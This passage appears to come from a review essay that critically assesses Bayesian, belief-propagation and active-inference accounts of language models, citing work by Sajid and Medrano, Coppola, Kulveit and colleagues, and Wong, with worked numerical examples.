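Because a language model's weights are fixed, a researcher can run it thousands of times from exactly the same state. This is an advantage over experiments on mice, since every trial changes the animal.

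Sajid and Medrano (2025), in *Dissociating model architectures from inference computations*, argue that this difference in design doesn't settle which computation a system performs. Some models of the brain use a hierarchy in which each level covers a longer stretch of time. To imitate one, Sajid and Medrano gave Gemma-2B passages from Sherlock Holmes and measured how surprising each word was after different amounts of preceding text. They either added one token at a time, up to 250, or doubled the context at each step. The change in surprise is

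−log P(word | longer context) + log P(word | shorter context)

The older the text was, the less it changed the predictions. The 250 one-token steps produced only about 70 independent patterns of change.

The conclusion that the transformer can imitate a hierarchy is weaker than it sounds. Extending the context from 64 to 128 tokens in one jump must give the same total change as 64 single steps, because the intermediate terms cancel. The hierarchy also came from the researchers' choice of contexts, not from the network. Their measure is still useful for showing how much of a model's expectation comes from text at a given distance.

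Hybrid models such as Qwen3.8-27B come closer to carrying a belief forward in time. Qwen3.8-27B's recurrent memory may be why steered beliefs lasted longer in it. That memory does not guarantee that the model weighs evidence correctly, and without written reasoning it still misjudged how much evidence 64 tosses provided.

### Is every transformer a Bayesian network?

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, makes a much stronger claim, that any transformer with sigmoid activations performs belief propagation, whatever its weights. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain propositions and the dependencies between them. Belief propagation estimates their probabilities by having neighbouring nodes exchange beliefs over several rounds. In its simplest form, a node whose neighbours send the probabilities m₀ and m₁ takes the value

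σ(logit m₀ + logit m₁)

where the sigmoid function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. On Coppola's account, attention collects the two beliefs and the feed-forward network combines them. In one example, Jack likes Jill with probability 0.8 and Jill likes Jack with probability 0.4, and the formula gives 0.73 for whether they date. This is correct if the two numbers are independent evidence about one proposition that starts at even odds. If dating simply required both to like each other, and their feelings were independent, the answer would be 0.32.

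To cover arbitrary weights, Coppola uses

σ(w₀ logit m₀ + w₁ logit m₁ + b)

and constructs the graph from the transformer's own weights. Coppola calls the proof "definitional", because the graph is set up so that the two computations match. In reply to the objection that this makes the theorem trivial, Coppola argues that nobody designed transformers as belief propagation, so the match is informative.

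Even so, the match with ordinary transformers is loose:

- The formula takes the log-odds of its inputs. A standard sigmoid feed-forward network, including the one Coppola writes out, applies the sigmoid to weighted sums of the inputs themselves.
- Belief propagation normally repeats its rounds on one graph. Most transformers have different weights in each layer, so each layer would be a single round on a different graph.
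- Large language models generally use other activation functions. Coppola accepts that a network with one of these, ReLU, can give the right outputs without computing the quantities in the proof.

Coppola's own experiment used ReLU, so it does not test the theorem about sigmoid networks. A transformer with about 5,000 parameters learned to give the probabilities for two connected variables with an average error of 0.00075, which is further evidence that small transformers can learn to produce exact posteriors.

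Even if the theorem holds for every set of weights, it can't identify a trained model's prior. Suppose a random number generator sets b to 0.7 before training. Coppola describes b as a prior bias, so with neutral messages the node would have a prior of 0.67, but no one could say what it was a prior for. The theorem applies equally before and after training, so it can't show what training added. Like Wald's theorem, it supplies a Bayesian description of a system without showing that the system uses the prior in that description. To call b the model's prior for "parrot", a researcher would have to show that the node represents parrots and that changing b shifts the answers by the expected amount, and those tests would be just as convincing without the theorem.

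Coppola also shows that a sigmoid transformer must have w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0 to give exact posteriors for every input. This makes b an even less promising place to look for a prior, because in the one case where the network is exactly Bayesian, b contains none and any prior would have to arrive as a message from another node.

Coppola also makes the testable prediction that a transformer reasoning over a structured knowledge base should have attention heads that find each neighbour by matching a single stored index. Finding such heads in a trained model, but not in one with random weights, would be evidence for belief propagation.

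### Language models as active-inference agents

Active inference is Friston's extension of free energy to action, in which an organism also acts to make its sensations match its predictions. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models fit this theory except that feedback from their actions is slow. Their outputs are actions because people publish them, follow the advice in them and connect them to other software. Some of the effects return as training text, but in 2023 developers trained a new generation only about once a year.

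Pezzulo, Parr, Cisek, Clark and Friston stressed the gap between language models and living things in a 2024 article. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, living things learn their generative models through purposeful interaction with the world, which grounds their knowledge in sensation and movement and makes outcomes matter to them. *Active inference goes to school* likewise calls language models' learning passive, and *Shared worlds, shared minds* adds that the models cannot choose what to read or ignore, or direct their own learning. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree and may mostly disappear as the loop between a model's outputs and its observations tightens.

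Since then, language models have begun to work as agents that run software and read the results, and reinforcement learning now trains them on the outcomes of their own attempts. Within a task, such an agent chooses what to read. But its weights normally stay fixed while it works, so it does not learn from its actions in the lasting way an animal does.

The two camps also explain false statements differently and suggest different remedies. Kulveit and colleagues compare training on internet text to overhearing conversations that keep switching between years, places and speakers. Someone who hears "Heretics must die!" can't tell whether it comes from a history, a fantasy tale or a video game. A model trained this way should produce some falsehoods, and they recommend training on documents in a more stable context. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) instead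 attributes false statements to the lack of feedback paths that would check internal predictions against the input. If better-organised training text greatly reduced false statements in an ordinary transformer, that would favour the first explanation.

### When the prior includes a goal

Learning from action complicates the meaning of a prior. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) compares an organism's predictions with a language model's. Both depend on past input, but the organism's predictions also depend on its need to keep its sensations within their usual range. An animal "expects" to be warm, for example, and moves to make this true, so its prior is partly a preference.

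Post-training can do something similar to a language model. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards preferred answers and penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. For one-word answers, the ideal result is

new log-odds = old log-odds + (difference in reward)/β

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the original log-odds for "eagle" against "parrot" are −3.0, the reward for "eagle" is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, the new log-odds are −1.0. The reward adds a constant, exactly as a change of prior would. This is the same ambiguity between prior and loss that arises in experiments on people. A researcher who has the original model can subtract its log-odds, but one who has only the finished model can't tell expectation from reward in this way. Here the difference does block a measurement, at least for models whose developers release only the final version.

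Agents raise a further problem because they choose their evidence. An agent that expects a parrot may search for pictures of parrots, so its prior affects the answer partly through what it finds. Researchers can measure the prior's direct effect by giving every run the same search results, and its total effect by letting the agent search freely.

### Adding action, hierarchy and memory

Rao and colleagues propose a new architecture with several of the missing parts. It has a hierarchical world model that predicts what will happen next, and separate policy networks that choose actions, including queries to memory. The policy networks send a copy of each command to the world model so it can anticipate the result. The paper's example is a soft avocado, which a person recognises by pressing it, while a language model has only associations between words.

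Such a design could make the prior easier to measure, because the world model would produce a prediction before the observation arrived, and preferences would be kept separately in the policy networks. But part of the case for it is out of date, because Rao and colleagues cite poor results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning from a few examples, and later models do much better on it.

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) goes further and proposes that robots use free energy as the single objective for both perception and action. Wong makes smaller changes to a mixture-of-experts router, which Wong describes as inspired by but not strictly derived from the free-energy principle. Besides precision, the router gains a fading memory of earlier tokens and a prediction of the next one. Wong tested it on sequences that switch from one domain to another. At the last token before the switch,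 an ordinary router gave the expert for the coming domain a probability of 0.006. Prediction alone did not help, memory alone raised the probability to 0.30, and both together raised it to 0.75.

The combination works because the memory fills up as the first domain continues, and the router learns that a full memory predicts a switch. The memory therefore acts as a clock, which would be much less useful in ordinary text, where topics change at irregular times. The ordinary router in this test also received only the current token. In a full transformer, attention has usually added information from earlier tokens before the router acts, so a separate memory could help much less.
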